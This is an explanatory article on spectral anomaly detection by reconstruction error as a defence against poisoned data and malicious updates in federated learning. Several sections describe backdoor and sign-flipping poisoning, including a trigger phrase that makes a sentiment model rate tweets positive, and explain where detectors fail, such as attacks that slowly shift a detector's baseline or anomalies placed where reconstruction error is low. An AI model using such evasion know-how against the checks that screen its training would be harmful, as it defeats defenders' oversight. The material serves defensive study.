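# Spectral anomaly detection as a defence: flagging abnormal data and model updates by reconstruction error

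## What is spectral anomaly detection?

Spectral anomaly detection finds abnormal items in a dataset. A detector compresses each item into a few numbers, rebuilds the item from those numbers, and treats a badly rebuilt item as suspect. The simplest form uses principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that projects data onto the few directions in which they vary most. Later forms use neural networks. Engineers have applied spectral anomaly detection to images, sensor readings and network traffic, and more recently to the training of machine-learning models, where an attacker may have caused the abnormality.

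In federated learning, a server might train a shared model with many phones. In each round, 100 phones train the current model on data that stays on the phone, and each sends back a model update, a long list of numbers giving its new weights or the change in them. Some senders may be attackers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) simulated this setting in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, with between 20 and 50 attackers among the 100. The server must decide which updates to discard before it averages the rest, and it cannot look at anyone's data to find out who is honest.

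The operator first gathers normal instances, which are examples of the kind the detector should accept, and fits an encoder and a decoder to them. The encoder maps an instance to a point in a low-dimensional latent space, and the decoder maps that point back to a full-size instance. Fitting adjusts both maps until the rebuilt normal instances are close to the originals. When a new instance x arrives, the encoder compresses it and the decoder rebuilds it as x̂. The detector then computes the reconstruction error, the distance ‖x − x̂‖, and flags x as an anomaly if the error exceeds a threshold. Because the maps are fitted only to normal instances, they should distort other kinds of instance. This expectation has a geometric basis, but it also has some known exceptions.

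PCA performs these steps with linear maps. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted latent space. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder and decoder output probability distributions instead of single points.

### Where the name comes from

The usual reference for the term is the survey *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), which sorts the field's techniques into six categories. "Spectral" is one of two categories that it added to those in earlier general surveys. It defines spectral techniques as those that approximate the data with a combination of attributes that carries most of the data's variability. These techniques assume that the data can be embedded in a lower-dimensional subspace in which normal instances and anomalies "appear significantly different". *Anomaly Detection* warns that they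 are of no use when the two do not separate in that subspace.

The word "spectral" comes from spectral theory, the mathematics of eigenvalues and eigenvectors. PCA's directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

The survey's spectral category covered more than compressing and rebuilding data. It included a 1996 technique by Parra and colleagues that measures an instance's projections onto the directions of low variance, which should be close to zero for a normal instance. This comes close to measuring what PCA leaves out. A 2003 technique by Shyu and colleagues, also in the category, uses the leading directions. It squares the projection onto each direction, divides by that direction's eigenvalue, and compares the sum of the results with a chi-square distribution. The survey put neural networks that reproduce their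 input, with the mean squared difference between input and output as the score, under classification.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, narrowed the term and included neural networks in it. They described spectral anomaly detection as finding a low-dimensional embedding of the data, mapping it back to the original space, and using the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Both PCA and autoencoders fit this description. Li and colleagues cited both works when they applied the method to model updates, and said they were the first to do so. They explained the name by the low-dimensional latent space in which normal and abnormal embeddings differ. Their detector was a VAE, which computes no eigenvectors, so by 2020 the word "spectral" had moved some way from its original meaning.

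Because of this drift, the assumption and the score no longer match. The 2009 assumption is that normal and anomalous instances differ inside the latent space, whereas reconstruction error measures the information lost in compressing an instance into that space. An instance can sit among the normal points after compression and still have a high reconstruction error, because the compression discarded what made it unusual. An instance can also sit far from the normal points and be reconstructed perfectly. A plot showing two separate groups of latent points is therefore weaker evidence for a reconstruction-based detector than it looks.

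Several other techniques are also called "spectral". In signal processing, a spectrum is the set of frequencies that make up a signal, and Fourier analysis finds it. Spectral clustering builds a graph with one node per instance, weights the links by similarity, and groups the nodes using eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) uses both in a single defence. Spectral clustering picks out suspicious clients, and a fast Fourier transform helps to combine the remaining updates. Neither operation rebuilds an update from a compressed version. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tracks how the concentration of singular values in parts of the model changes over a client's repeated appearances.

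Scores that measure how far an instance lies along a leading direction are easy to confuse with reconstruction error, since both can start from the same PCA. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced such a score for poisoned training examples, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies one to each client's own dataset, on the reasoning that a shared trigger creates a dominant direction of its own. Suppose normal data spread out along the horizontal axis around the origin, and PCA keeps only that axis. The point (10, 0) lies far along the leading direction, so this kind of score flags it, but its reconstruction error is zero. The point (0, 2) has no extent along the leading direction, so only its reconstruction error, which is 2, reveals that it is abnormal.

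The method often appears under other names. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) computes an "orthogonal energy" for each client's update, which is the length of the part lying outside a PCA subspace. This is PCA's reconstruction error, apart from how the mean is handled. *SecureFed* (2025) treats a high autoencoder error on a client's update as a usual sign of anomalous or malicious activity, and *Federated Attention Autoencoders with a Stochastic Aggregation Scheme for Anomaly Detection* (2026) refers only to reconstruction models.

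### What the detector learns from

Chandola and colleagues grouped anomaly detectors by the labels available for training. A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both normal instances and anomalies, so it is an ordinary classifier with very unequal classes. A semi-supervised detector, in their usage, learns from normal instances only. An unsupervised detector works on unlabelled data and raises many false alarms unless normal instances are far more frequent than anomalies.

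Training only on normal data suits a defender who cannot list attacks in advance, and An and Cho worked this way. They trained on 80 per cent of the normal instances and tested on the other 20 per cent plus all the anomalies. They still had to decide what counted as normal. On a 1999 collection of network traffic with four classes of attack, they trained one set of detectors on ordinary traffic alone and another on everything except the attack class under test, so "normal" for the second set included the other three classes. The VAE got better at ranking three of the four attack classes under the wider definition. A detector of this type measures only how far an input departs from the training data the operator chose, not whether the input is harmful.

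Unlabelled mixtures are easier to obtain, but any anomalies in them influence the encoder and decoder, which may then rebuild similar anomalies well. An attacker can exploit this. Tripathi and colleagues fit their subspace to averages accepted in earlier rounds, which they presume to be mostly clean, after discarding those with the largest and smallest length. One of the attacks they designed against their own defence gradually poisons this history until the subspace shifts. Li and colleagues did not train their detector on client submissions. They assumed that the server has a public dataset, trained the same kind of model on it centrally, and used the weights from each step as normal examples.

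### How researchers score a detector

Return to the 100 updates and suppose that 30 are malicious and 70 honest. A detector flags 33 of them, with this result:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 27 | 3 |
| Honest | 6 | 64 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 27 out of 33, or 0.82. Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, 27 out of 30, or 0.90. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.82 × 0.90 / (0.82 + 0.90), or 0.86. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a detector cannot get a good F1 score by flagging almost nothing.

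Unlike these figures, AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal instance. The example contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one malicious and one honest update. If the malicious update has the larger error in 1,995 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

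F1 also depends on how common anomalies are, which makes comparisons between studies unreliable. Flagging all 100 updates in the example would give an F1 of 0.46, or 0.67 if there were 50 attackers, without detecting anything. An and Cho's network data are an extreme case. Their VAE, trained only on ordinary traffic, reached an F1 of 0.98 on denial-of-service attacks but an AUC of only 0.795. There are 3.9 million denial-of-service records and about 195,000 normal records in the test set as they describe it, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.976.

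When anomalies are rare, a detector can have a high AUC but a low F1. On the 520 records of U2R attacks, the VAE trained under the wider definition of normal had an AUC of 0.921 and an F1 of 0.347. The test set also held close to 990,000 other records, so wrongly flagging one in a thousand of them would produce nearly twice as many false alarms as there were attacks. The VAE ranked the records well, but most of those it flagged would still have been false alarms.

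### Federated learning and poisoning

The server and its phones are an instance of federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed as a way to train on data too private or too bulky to collect. At the start of each round the server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model for a while on its own examples and returns the result. The server then combines the results by Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

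new model = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the set of weights from client k, n_k is the number of examples that client holds, and n is the total number of examples held by the participating clients. If two clients take part, with 600 and 200 examples, their models count for three quarters and one quarter of the average.

Clients may instead send the change in weights. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a system in which each client multiplies its change by n_k and reports n_k alongside. The resulting average is the same, but the individual vectors are quite different, so a detector has to be trained on the same form of update that it will later check. The vectors are also long. The two digit-recognition networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments, which are small by current standards, had 199,210 and 1,663,370 weights. Li and colleagues gave their detector a small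 random sample of each update's coordinates, called a surrogate vector, instead of the whole update.

Honest updates differ because people produce different data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across clients if each client's examples are a random draw from the common pool. Every client's loss is then, on average, the loss that the server wants to reduce. When data are non-IID, McMahan and colleagues allow that a client's loss could be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Li and colleagues used a common experimental version of non-IID data, in which images of handwritten digits are sorted by label and distributed so that most clients hold only two digits. A client that has seen only 3s and 8s moves the model in a different direction from other clients, so it may look like an attacker to a server that checks for unusual updates, even if it is honest.

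Poisoning means supplying harmful training data or model updates to damage or steer the trained model. Mármol Campos and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker corrupts a client's examples and then trains as usual, from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the weights after training. In federated learning, both reach the server as model updates.

In untargeted poisoning, attackers try to make the model worse in general. In a sign-flipping attack, malicious clients reverse the sign of every number in their updates. If 100 clients have equal weight and would all honestly send the same change g, then 30 flipped updates reduce the average to 0.4g, and 50 reduce it to zero, so the model stops learning. Flipped updates are as long as honest ones, so a limit on length does not catch them. Another untargeted attack is to add large random noise to the updates.

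A backdoor is narrower, making the model misbehave only on inputs that the attacker has chosen. Li and colleagues tested one that led an image classifier to read 7s as 5s, and another that made a sentiment model rate any tweet containing "I ate a sandwich" as positive. Since a backdoored model still behaves correctly on most inputs, its update can look much like a benign one. Tripathi and colleagues note that such an update may have only a small component outside the normal subspace, which would make its reconstruction error low. Chandola and colleagues had already noted the general problem in 2009 that people who cause anomalies on purpose adapt them to look normal.

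Many other defences replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme updates cannot move far, such as a median, without deciding which clients are malicious. Spectral anomaly detection instead tries to identify the malicious updates and gives those it flags no weight. If it classifies every update correctly, the attack has no effect on that round. If it flags an honest client by mistake, that client's update is lost, and with non-IID data no other client may hold certain kinds of example.

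Spectral anomaly detection can defend a machine-learning system by screening the data that enter a model or the model updates that a server averages. When it screens data, each instance is an image, a network record or a stretch of sensor readings. Whoever runs the detector can usually inspect the flagged items, and normal examples tend to be plentiful. When it screens updates, each instance is a vector of weights that means little to a human reader. The server has to act on it within the round, and a malicious update that gets through alters the model that every client receives next. Normal examples are also harder to get, because the server has never seen the data used to produce the updates.

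## Why should abnormal instances reconstruct worse?

Suppose that normal instances lie close to a low-dimensional surface, and that the encoder and decoder have learned this surface. Reconstructing an instance then moves it onto the surface, and the reconstruction error is the distance it moves. This error is small for normal instances and larger for instances that lie away from the surface.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the first supposition the manifold assumption and gives natural images as one example. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, inside a space of higher dimension. An image of 28 × 28 grey pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, but pictures of real things vary in far fewer ways, such as position, rotation, size and shape. Most other points in that space look like static. In PCA the surface is flat, so the method is simple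 enough to work by hand.

### The PCA residual

Take N normal instances, each a row of m numbers. PCA first centres the data by subtracting the mean of the training instances from every instance. It then finds the direction along which the centred data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the first d of these directions, each of length 1. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, write the two maps for a centred instance x as:

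encode: z = xV

decode: x̂ = zVᵀ = xVVᵀ

The rebuilt x̂ is the point of the subspace closest to x, so the two maps split x into a part inside the subspace and a residual at right angles to it:

x = xVVᵀ + (x − xVVᵀ)

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths add up:

‖x‖² = ‖xVVᵀ‖² + ‖x − xVVᵀ‖²

The last term is the squared reconstruction error. Squaring the error does not change how instances rank, and neither does dividing it by m, as Bouman and Heskes do.

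The same equation shows why PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance. The left-hand side has a fixed sum over the training data, so choosing V to maximise the sum of the first term on the right minimises the sum of the second. No other d-dimensional flat subspace gives the training data a lower total squared error.

For example, suppose that normal points in the plane lie near the diagonal, with their mean at the origin, and that d = 1. The leading direction is v = (1, 1)/√2, and projecting a point onto it replaces both coordinates with their average. The point (3, 3.2) becomes (3.1, 3.1), which leaves a residual of (−0.1, 0.1) and a squared error of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The point (3, −1) becomes (1, 1), which leaves a residual of (2, −2) and a squared error of 4 + 4 = 8.

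If the normal points run from about −5 to 5 along each axis, neither coordinate of (3, −1) is unusual. The point is also closer to the mean than (3, 3.2), with a squared distance of 10 against 19.24. Only the combination is abnormal, because the two coordinates are nearly equal in every normal point. A check on each coordinate separately would miss this, and so would a limit on vector length.

Centring can matter a great deal when the instances are model updates. Suppose honest clients send updates near (2, 0) that differ mainly in the second coordinate, such as (2, 0.3) and (2, −0.3). After centring, the leading direction lies along the second coordinate. A client that flips the sign of its update sends (−2, 0), which is (−4, 0) relative to the mean and has a squared error of 16. Without centring, the leading direction lies along the first coordinate, because every honest update has a 2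 there. The flipped update lies along that direction too, so its error is zero.

### How many directions to keep

Dropping directions introduces some reconstruction error even for normal instances. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that the squared error remaining on the training data equals the sum of all the eigenvalues minus the sum of the d that PCA keeps. This difference is the variation along the discarded directions, so it is small if normal instances vary mostly along a few directions.

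Anomalies need not follow the same pattern. A disturbance with no preferred direction spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all m directions, so a share of (m − d)/m falls in the residual. For images of 784 pixels with 16 directions kept, that share is 98 per cent. Compression therefore removes most of the normal variation from the score but hardly any of the disturbance. This benefit disappears if normal instances vary equally in all directions, because 98 per cent of their variation then falls in the residual too. The calculation does not cover attackers, because they can choose the direction of the disturbance.

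The two points from the worked example show what happens at the extremes:

| Directions kept (d) | Squared error of (3, 3.2) | Squared error of (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.24 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the detector keeps no directions, it reconstructs every point as the mean, and the normal point has a larger error than the anomaly. Keeping both directions makes every reconstruction exact, so the error is zero for every point and can't distinguish the anomaly.

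Between these extremes, the choice of d trades false alarms against missed anomalies. PCA's subspaces are nested (the subspace for d = 5 contains the one for d = 4), so an extra direction never raises an instance's error. At a fixed threshold, raising d therefore removes false alarms but lets more anomalies through. Lowering d has the opposite effect, and the first normal instances to be wrongly flagged are usually those that vary in a legitimate but uncommon way, because uncommon variation adds little to the variance and falls among the discarded directions. In federated learning, these may be the updates of an honest client whose data differ from every other client's. An operator who resets the threshold for each d must instead consider whether an extra direction lowers the errors of normal instances more than those of anomalies.

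### Linear autoencoders find the same subspace

An autoencoder replaces the two matrix multiplications with neural networks, an encoder f and a decoder g. Training minimises the mean squared reconstruction error:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖²

The weights start at random values. In each step the network encodes and decodes some training instances, computes the loss and its gradient with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Training ends when the loss stops falling.

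If both networks are linear, this procedure reconstructs instances as PCA does. Plaut (2018) derives this result in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*. A linear layer can include a bias, a constant that it adds to its output. With the best decoder bias, the loss depends only on the centred data, so the network does its own centring. For any given decoder, the best encoder is the decoder's pseudoinverse, the matrix that sends each instance to the code whose decoded version is closest to it. Together, the two project each instance at right angles onto the subspace that the decoder can reach. The best choice of subspace is the one that PCA finds.

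The optimal weights are not unique. *PCAE* (2026) states that an encoder and decoder are optimal if and only if, in the notation used here, they have the form VC and C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible d × d matrix C. C cancels when the two are multiplied, so the rebuilt instance is xVVᵀ, as in PCA. For points near the diagonal, one optimal encoder adds the two coordinates, and its decoder sets both coordinates to half the sum. This pair encodes the point (3, −1) as 2 and rebuilds it as (1, 1). An encoder that computes ten times the sum is also optimal if its decoder divides by 20.

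Bourlard and Kamp had analysed linear autoencoders in 1988 using the singular value decomposition, a standard way to compute PCA. Baldi and Hornik added a description of the whole loss surface. It has a single minimum, apart from changes of C, and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in some direction. Gradient descent therefore cannot end in a worse local minimum, although Baldi and Hornik pointed out that it could in theory stall at a saddle point.

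Because C is arbitrary, two linear autoencoders trained on the same data can stretch and rotate the latent space differently while giving every instance the same reconstruction error. Distances between latent points may therefore depend on the training run, but the error does not. Plaut trained a linear autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits from 784 numbers to 16. The decoder's columns looked nothing like PCA's directions, but a singular value decomposition of the decoder's weights recovered those directions up to sign. A linear autoencoder's coordinates, unlike PCA's, are correlated and not ordered by importance, so an operator who wants a smaller d has to train a new network.

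### What nonlinear layers add

A flat subspace describes curved data badly. Suppose normal points lie on the curve (t, t²), with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. One number, t, is enough to specify any of them. PCA with d = 1 keeps the horizontal direction and rebuilds every point at the average height of 1/3. The normal point (1, 1) becomes (1, 1/3), with a squared error of 0.44. The point (0, 0.8) lies well above the curve, but it becomes (0, 1/3), with a squared error of only 0.22, so PCA ranks this anomaly as more normal than (1, 1).

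An autoencoder can do better with the same single number. If its encoder outputs the first coordinate and its decoder turns t into (t, t²), the normal point has an error of zero, and the anomaly, rebuilt as (0, 0), has a squared error of 0.64. The improvement depends on a nonlinear decoder, because a linear one puts every rebuilt point on a flat surface, whatever the encoder does, and PCA already finds the best flat surface. Bourlard and Kamp reached the corresponding result in 1988 for networks with a nonlinear hidden layer and a linear output.

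A decoder's learned range is the set of outputs it can produce from encoded inputs, which here is the curve. An ideal detector would score an instance by its distance to this set. PCA does this exactly because its encoder always finds the closest point of the subspace, but a nonlinear encoder may choose a point farther away. For example, the points on the curve closest to (0, 0.8) are near (±0.55, 0.3), at a squared distance of 0.55, while the reconstruction error is 0.64. The reconstruction error can never be smaller than the distance to the learned range, but it can be larger. Training improves the encoder's choice of point only for inputs like those in the training data.

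As *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* points out, an autoencoder free to compute any function could minimise its loss by copying its input. It would learn nothing about the data, and anomalies would have zero error too. The usual remedy is a bottleneck, a latent space with far fewer dimensions than the input. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) supports this with an argument from information theory. Later layers cannot restore information lost at the bottleneck, so a network cannot copy every input if its latent space is too small to preserve all the information in each one.

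An autoencoder that cannot copy every input perfectly may still copy many inputs that it should not. The latent dimension d also limits an autoencoder less strictly than it limits PCA, because a large enough decoder can bend even a one-dimensional curve until it passes close to every training instance, including any anomalies. The reconstruction errors therefore depend on the size of the network and the length of training as well as on d.

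Researchers have other ways of restricting the network:

- A denoising autoencoder receives an instance with added noise and learns to output the clean original, so it must learn to undo small departures from the normal pattern.
- A contractive autoencoder pays a penalty if its latent point changes quickly when the input changes.
- A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty for using many latent coordinates at once, and its latent space may even be larger than the input.

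These restrictions change the shape of the learned range, so each is also an assumption about what normal data look like. Kernel PCA instead handles curved data by applying PCA after a fixed nonlinear transformation of the inputs and measuring the error in the transformed space.

### The variational autoencoder

A VAE models how the data arise. The model first draws a latent point z from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution. It then draws an instance x from a distribution p(x|z), whose parameters the decoder computes from z. Training should make the normal instances probable under this model, but the probability of an instance, p(x), is an average of p(x|z) over every possible z, which takes too much computation to evaluate.

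The encoder makes the problem manageable. Given x, it outputs the mean and variance of a distribution q(z|x) over the latent points that could plausibly have produced x. Training then maximises a quantity that can never exceed log p(x), called the evidence lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here E_q is an average over latent points drawn from q(z|x). The first term is high when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original instance. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. This term penalises the encoder when its output differs from the prior. For example, for a single latent coordinate with variance 1, moving the mean from 0 to 2 raises the divergence by 2²/2 = 2.

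The two sides of the bound differ by the divergence between q(z|x) and the true distribution of z given x. An and Cho mistakenly write the prior in place of that true distribution when they derive the bound, but their final bound is the standard one.

A gradient cannot pass directly through a random draw, so the network draws ε from a standard normal distribution and computes z = μ + σε, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from the encoder. All the randomness is then in ε, and the gradient can pass through μ and σ.

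In the simplest version, the decoder outputs only a mean x̂ and gives every variable a variance of 1. Then log p(x|z) = −½‖x − x̂‖² plus a constant, so maximising the first term of the bound minimises the squared error. This VAE is close to an ordinary autoencoder with noise in its latent space and a penalty that keeps the latent points near the origin.

An and Cho let the decoder output a variance for each variable as well, and replaced reconstruction error with a score that they called the reconstruction probability. To score an instance x, their detector takes these steps:

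1. The encoder computes the mean and standard deviation of the latent distribution for x.
2. The detector draws L latent points from that distribution.
3. For each latent point, the decoder computes a mean and a variance for every variable in the instance.
4. The detector computes the probability of the original x under each of these L output distributions.
5. It averages the L results, and flags x if the average is below a threshold α.

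The last comparison is the reverse of the one for reconstruction error, since a low probability indicates an anomaly. An and Cho mistakenly write in one sentence that instances with a high reconstruction probability are classified as anomalies, but their algorithm flags instances whose probability is below α, and their later discussion is consistent with the algorithm.

The new score can reverse a ranking based on squared error. Suppose each instance has two variables, and at every latent point the decoder gives the first a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.1. Instance A differs from the predicted mean only in the first variable, by 2, and instance B differs only in the second, by 0.5.

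| | Squared error | Misses in standard deviations | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 and 0 | −0.73 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 and 5 | −12.73 |

A's squared error is sixteen times B's, but under the decoder's distribution A is an ordinary fluctuation and B is about 160,000 times less probable. The log-probability divides each squared error by twice the variance that the decoder predicts for that variable, so a small error counts heavily where normal data hardly vary. This weighting is useful when the variables have different units or noise levels, as network records and sensor readings often do. With plain reconstruction error, the operator has to weight the variables by rescaling the data.

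An and Cho's text and algorithm also differ on what to average. The text defines the score as the average of log p(x|z), but the algorithm averages p(x|z) itself. The two averages can rank instances differently, so anyone comparing results from two implementations needs to know which one each uses. Suppose two latent samples give one instance probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, and give another 0.02 both times. The plain average is 0.0505 for the first instance and 0.02 for the second, so the first ranks as more normal. Averaging the logarithms gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, which is 0.01 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the second ranks as more normal.

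An and Cho argued that a probability is also a more objective score, because 1 per cent means the same for any data. For continuous variables, though, the decoder outputs a probability density, which depends on the units. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres divides its density by 1,000 without changing the instance, so a threshold on this score still has to be set for each dataset.

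The decoder can also hide an anomaly by predicting a large output variance. If it had predicted a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1 for the second variable of instance B, the miss of 0.5 would have been only one standard deviation. Training teaches the decoder suitable variances for normal instances but doesn't determine what it predicts for other inputs. An and Cho presumed that anomalies would produce more widely spread latent points and so lower probabilities, but a large output variance can have the opposite effect. The score also omits the divergence term, so a latent point far from all the normal ones does not lower the reconstruction probability if the decoder rebuilds the instance well.

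### The unproved premise

All these methods depend on anomalies having larger reconstruction errors than normal instances, but none is trained directly to produce that difference. An autoencoder's loss is averaged over the training data, which consist of normal instances, so training reduces their errors. Anomalies are not included in that average, so their errors may rise, fall or stay the same.

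The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, makes this point about a search for new physics at CERN, where an autoencoder trained on simulated jets of known particles should reconstruct unfamiliar jets badly. Training teaches the network to reconstruct normal data with low error, but does nothing to stop it from reconstructing other inputs just as well. Any anomalies among those inputs get the same low scores as normal instances.

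A model trained to maximise the probability of its data must lower the probability of other inputs, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over all possible inputs. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) observe in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* that reconstruction error has no such fixed total, so an autoencoder could in principle have a low error everywhere. They add the constraint by defining a probability from the error, p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T)/Ω, where ℓ(x) is the reconstruction error, T is a constant and Ω makes the total equal 1. Each training step then lowers the error on real instances and raises it on instances that the model generates, which tend to come from regions where its error is low. Ordinary autoencoder training only lowers the error on real instances. A VAE does define a proper probability distribution, but Yoon and colleagues note that VAEs also reconstruct outliers,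 for reasons that were unclear when they wrote.

The restriction on the network, not the loss, therefore keeps the error high away from the normal data. PCA restricts reconstructions to a flat subspace of d dimensions, and an instance's error is its distance from that subspace. An anomaly can lie exactly on the subspace, and Bouman and Heskes prove that some points arbitrarily far from all the normal data do. For a nonlinear autoencoder, even the shape of the learned range is uncertain beyond the training data, because it depends on the architecture, the activation functions and the random initial weights.

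## When are abnormal instances reconstructed well?

In the earlier example of normal points near the diagonal, PCA replaces both coordinates of a point with their average, so it reconstructs (300, 300) with zero error. This point lies more than 400 units from the nearest normal point, yet the detector ranks it as more normal than (3, 3.2), which has a squared error of 0.02.

### Zero error far from the normal data

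Bouman and Heskes prove that every PCA detector has such points, building on Bourlard and Kamp's analysis from 1988. The columns of V, the d directions that the detector keeps, have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. Take any d numbers c and decode them to the point a = cVᵀ. The detector rebuilds a as

aVVᵀ = c(VᵀV)Vᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so its error is zero. The point can also be arbitrarily far from the normal data. Let x be a training instance and p = xVVᵀ its projection. The vector x − p is at right angles to the subspace and a − p lies within it, so by Pythagoras' theorem

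‖x − a‖² = ‖x − p‖² + ‖a − p‖²

The distance from x to a is therefore at least ‖a − p‖. Bouman and Heskes start with a at the outer edge of the projected training data and move it outwards along the subspace, away from all the projections. Its distance to every training instance grows without limit, while its reconstruction error stays at zero. The proof also covers linear autoencoders, because the matrices C and C⁻¹ cancel.

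This shows that such points exist, not that anomalies often fall on them. A disturbance with no preferred direction almost never lies exactly in the subspace, but a fault that exaggerates the normal pattern can. If two sensors normally agree and an amplifier fault multiplies both readings by 60, then (5, 5) becomes (300, 300), which still lies in the subspace. A range check on each coordinate would catch this fault but miss (3, −1), which PCA catches.

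### Extrapolation in nonlinear networks

Most modern autoencoders use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Wherever the same units are active, the network is a linear map plus a constant. Bouman and Heskes suggest that only a few units are active at the edge of the data, and that none switch on or off beyond it. In that case, the network applies the same linear map however far out the input lies, so anomalies in a direction that the map preserves have a low error. The encoder and decoder usually don't match perfectly, but if the network reproduced 99 per cent of each further step, the error would grow by only 1 unit for every 100 units travelled.

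They found this behaviour in small ReLU networks with a single latent coordinate. After training on 100 points from one round cluster, a network had lower error in a region well outside the cluster than in much of the area the normal points occupied. Networks trained on noisy points along the curve (t, t²) extrapolated in the same way. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did better on a single cluster but left a strip of low error between two clusters. Deep networks made entirely of sigmoid units are also hard to train, and image autoencoders typically use ReLUs everywhere except the output, which uses a sigmoid.

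To test a more realistic network, Bouman and Heskes trained an image autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of latent points into images, passed each image back through the network and measured its error. One point away from the normal digits decoded to an image that shared some features with them but resembled none. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47, about 600 times as large. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for normal images. (Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so a mean squared error could not exceed 1. The reported figures must use some other scale, but this should not affect the comparison.)

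Part of the contrast comes from how the images were made. A decoder's output lies in its learned range by definition, whereas two latent coordinates cannot hold all the detail of a real 4. The test shows that a detector can accept an obvious anomaly, but not how often such anomalies would occur.

The failure was also inconsistent. With some random seeds and choices of normal digits, Bouman and Heskes could not easily find such a region, and some regions vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Not every low-error region is harmful. One at the edge of the 1s decoded to a slanted 1, which a user might want the detector to accept. An operator who has only normal data cannot tell how often a network will fail, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the trained network for these regions, though an attacker could run the same search. A grid is enough for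 two latent dimensions, and they propose gradient-based optimisation for larger latent spaces.

### Gaps between normal groups

Abnormal instances that lie between groups of normal ones can also have low reconstruction errors. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) explain this geometrically in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*. Suppose every normal point in three-dimensional space lies on the x-axis or the y-axis. A linear detector that rebuilds (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) perfectly must also rebuild their sum, (1, 1, 0), because a linear map sends a sum of inputs to the sum of their outputs. Linearity also makes it rebuild every other point in the plane of the two axes, including (5, 5, 0), which is 5 units from the nearest normal point. It can still detect anomalies outside the plane, such as (0, 0, 1).

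The smallest flat subspace containing all the normal groups is their "join", and Yamaç and colleagues call this failure "join blindness". If a detector's learned range is the join and all the anomalies lie inside it, every instance scores zero and the AUC is 0.5. The ideal learned range is the union of the groups, here the two axes, because adding anything to it can only reduce an anomaly's distance from it. This requires a nonlinear map, such as one that keeps whichever of the first two coordinates is larger in size and sets the others to zero. That map would rebuild every normal point exactly but turn (3, 2, 0) into (3, 0, 0), with an error of 2. Ordinary training does not favour it over the linear map, because both have zero error on normal data.

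Too little capacity causes the opposite failure, "meet preference". Suppose half the normal points lie in the xz-plane and half in the yz-plane, with equal variance along each axis of their own plane. The z-axis, which the planes share, is their "meet". All the points vary along z, but only half vary along x and the other half along y, so the overall variance along z is twice that along x or y. PCA with d = 1 keeps z and reconstructs the normal point (2, 0, 1) as (0, 0, 1), with an error of 2. The preference strengthens as the number of groups grows. With ten equal groups, PCA keeps a direction specific to one group ahead of a shared direction only if that group's variance along its specific direction is more than ten times the variance along the shared one. Meet preference can cause false alarms on normal instances, particularly those that differ most from the shared pattern.

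Yamaç and colleagues illustrated these effects with toy data from two normal subspaces that share only the origin. The one-dimensional network shows the loss of normal detail but not meet preference, because the subspaces have no direction in common.

| Network | Mean error, normal | Mean error, anomalies | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 latent dimensions | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU, 2 latent dimensions | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
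| Linear, 1 latent dimension | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

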